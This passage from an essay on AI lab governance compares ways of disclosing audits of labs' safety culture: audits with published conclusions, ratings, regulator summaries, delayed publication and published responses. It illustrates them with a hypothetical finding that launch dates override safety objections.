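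The auditors would test models, read governance records and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues list safety culture among the things that change slowly and need a thorough assessment from time to time. Software would monitor faster changes, and a serious incident would prompt a separate review. Each conclusion would come with the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically when they were no longer met. This would prevent the very old ratings that are a problem for the CQC in England.

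The scheme would suit some cultural questions better than others. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with detailed standards, but no standard specifies how willing researchers should be to delay a launch. An auditor of safety culture could more easily check a specific claim, such as a lab's statement that its safety team can stop any release. A lab that made few such claims would give the auditor less to contradict. AAL-4 would not fully solve the problem of fear either, because employees can keep quiet even when their company is entirely honest with its auditor.

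An audit report would set out its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The board, the executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, and outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but should not unduly influence the conclusions. The executive summary suggests that "auditors and companies" could publish the public version, which leaves open who would write it. A company that wrote the summary could choose which conclusions to emphasise, whereas METR wrote its own public report on four companies, none of which could veto it.

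Brundage and colleagues recognize that auditors can become too close to the companies that pay them. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, companies to use standard contracts so they can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and people to wait before moving between an auditor and a lab. They also want a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors, which would help only as long as that body remained independent.

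### Four other compromises

An assessor could publish a rating and keep the report private. People without expertise can easily use a rating, and an insurer or a government department could make a minimum rating a condition of doing business. A one-word rating also reveals very little about sources or technical secrets. But outsiders can't check whether the evidence supports the rating, and the lab has a strong reason to dispute it in private. If the lab loses, it may look for another assessor. When American accounting firms reviewed one another, those that received a poor overall opinion were more likely to change reviewers.

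Another possibility is to give the full report to a regulator and a summary to the public. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the first part for audit inspections: the PCAOB must send its inspection reports to the SEC and the relevant state authorities. The best argument for this arrangement is that somebody with legal powers reads the unflattering details while the secrets stay within a small group. But if the lab writes the summary, "researchers are afraid to object" can become "staff suggested improvements to our launch process". The assessor should write it instead, or the regulator should, as DNB does in its anonymous thematic reports. The regulator may also fail to act, or act too late, as the Federal Reserve did with Silicon Valley Bank.

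If an assessment is published after a fixed delay, nobody needs to decide whether the lab has fixed the fault. The lab can't keep the finding private by producing training records, and many technical details will have become harmless by the time it comes out. Historians, courts and other assessors could eventually check the assessor's work too. The danger is that the delay keeps being extended. A lab might ask for six more months because its next model uses the same security system, and an assessor who hopes to be invited back might agree. The Federal Reserve applies the same five-year delay to every transcript of its rate-setting meetings, which leaves little to negotiate. A lab and its assessor could agree on a date in advance and leave the text with a third party instructed to publish it then. Even so, a long delay would make the finding useless to anyone deciding whether to buy the lab's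 current model.

A lab could also publish its response to the assessment. It would promise, in its own words, specific changes by specific dates, and a journalist or a court could later hold it to them. Managers might cooperate more because they control the text. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the PCAOB to attach a firm's response to the report, after removing confidential material. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Exposes Further Problems with Ernst & Young Audits* reported that Ernst & Young also asked to attach a statement when the PCAOB released old criticisms of it. The PCAOB agreed but said it was not endorsing the statement. In both cases, readers could compare the response with the criticism. Without that comparison, a lab that publishes only its response can answer an easier criticism than the one it received.

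### How the six designs compare

The entries below are judgements rather than measurements. They assume that the assessor never reveals who said what.

| Design | Staff candour | Managers' candour | Outside pressure | Resistance to company control | Protection from hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional publication | Good | Fairly good, since a repair keeps the finding private | Strong if the lab believes the threat | Medium; the lab will argue over what counts as a repair | Good for faults that a repair removes |
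| Audit of secret material with published conclusions | Good | Medium | Fairly strong | Medium; depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Good |
| Public rating, private report | Good | Fairly poor, since one remark could lower the grade | Strong but crude | Poor if the lab can change assessors | Very good |
| Full report to a regulator, public summary | Good | Medium; managers may fear penalties | Strong from a determined regulator, weaker from the public | Good if the assessor writes the summary, poor if the lab does | Good if the regulator keeps secrets |
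| Publication after a delay | Good | Medium | Weak until the date approaches | Good if nobody can extend the delay | Good for hazards that fade |
| Published response | Good | Good | Weak unless the response contains dated promises | Poor | Very good |

Staff candour hardly varies across the six designs, because all of them can protect sources equally well. Managers' candour varies more, and nobody has measured it for any of these designs at an AI lab. How well a design protects against a hazard depends partly on how quickly the hazard fades.

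The designs can also be combined. The PCAOB publishes some findings at once, holds others back for a year, sends the report to the SEC and attaches the firm's response.

### One finding under each design

Suppose an assessor interviews 40 researchers at a lab in January 2027. Twenty-six say that launch dates override safety objections, and the assessor finds records showing that managers approved three launches despite written objections. The assessor gives the full report to the executives and the board on 1 March 2027. The lab plans to release its next model in June. In the table, any summary, rating or response comes out in May.

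| Design | What the public reads before the June launch | What it reads later |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional publication, 12 months | Nothing about this finding | Nothing if the lab satisfies the assessor; otherwise the full finding, between July 2028 and March 2031 at the PCAOB's past speed |
| Audit of secret material with published conclusions | "We could not confirm the company's claim that safety staff can delay a launch", with the assurance level | An updated conclusion after the next audit |
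| Public rating, private report | "Requires improvement" | A new rating after the next assessment |
| Full report to a regulator, public summary | "Most researchers interviewed said that launch dates override safety objections", if the assessor writes it | Any order that the regulator makes public |
| Publication after two years | Nothing | The full finding, on 1 March 2029 |
| Published response | "From September, the head of safety will be able to delay any launch" | Whether the lab says it kept its promise |

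A customer deciding in June whether to buy the new model would learn the most from the regulator's summary or the auditor's conclusion. She would learn from the rating that something was wrong, but she might guess that the problem was the lab's paperwork. The response might reassure her if she didn't notice that the change comes three months after the launch. She would learn nothing under conditional or delayed publication, although a large customer might find out by asking.

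The regulator is the outsider best placed to affect the June launch because it could read the report in March and ask whether anyone had objected to the new model. Under the conditional rule, the lab could release the model without changing its habits and still have nine months left to correct them. An assessor could set the deadline at the next major launch instead of 12 months away, but the lab might then rush a superficial fix to protect the launch date, which was the original problem.

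The 26 researchers know what they told the assessor, so they will recognise if the public version is too mild, though their contracts may prevent them from saying so. If nothing is published, they will learn only what managers choose to tell them. Some may conclude that the assessor ignored them and say less next time, so keeping a finding private can also make staff less candid. The assessor could reduce this risk by briefing the staff in confidence, but at a lab with thousands of employees the finding would probably reach a journalist fairly soon.
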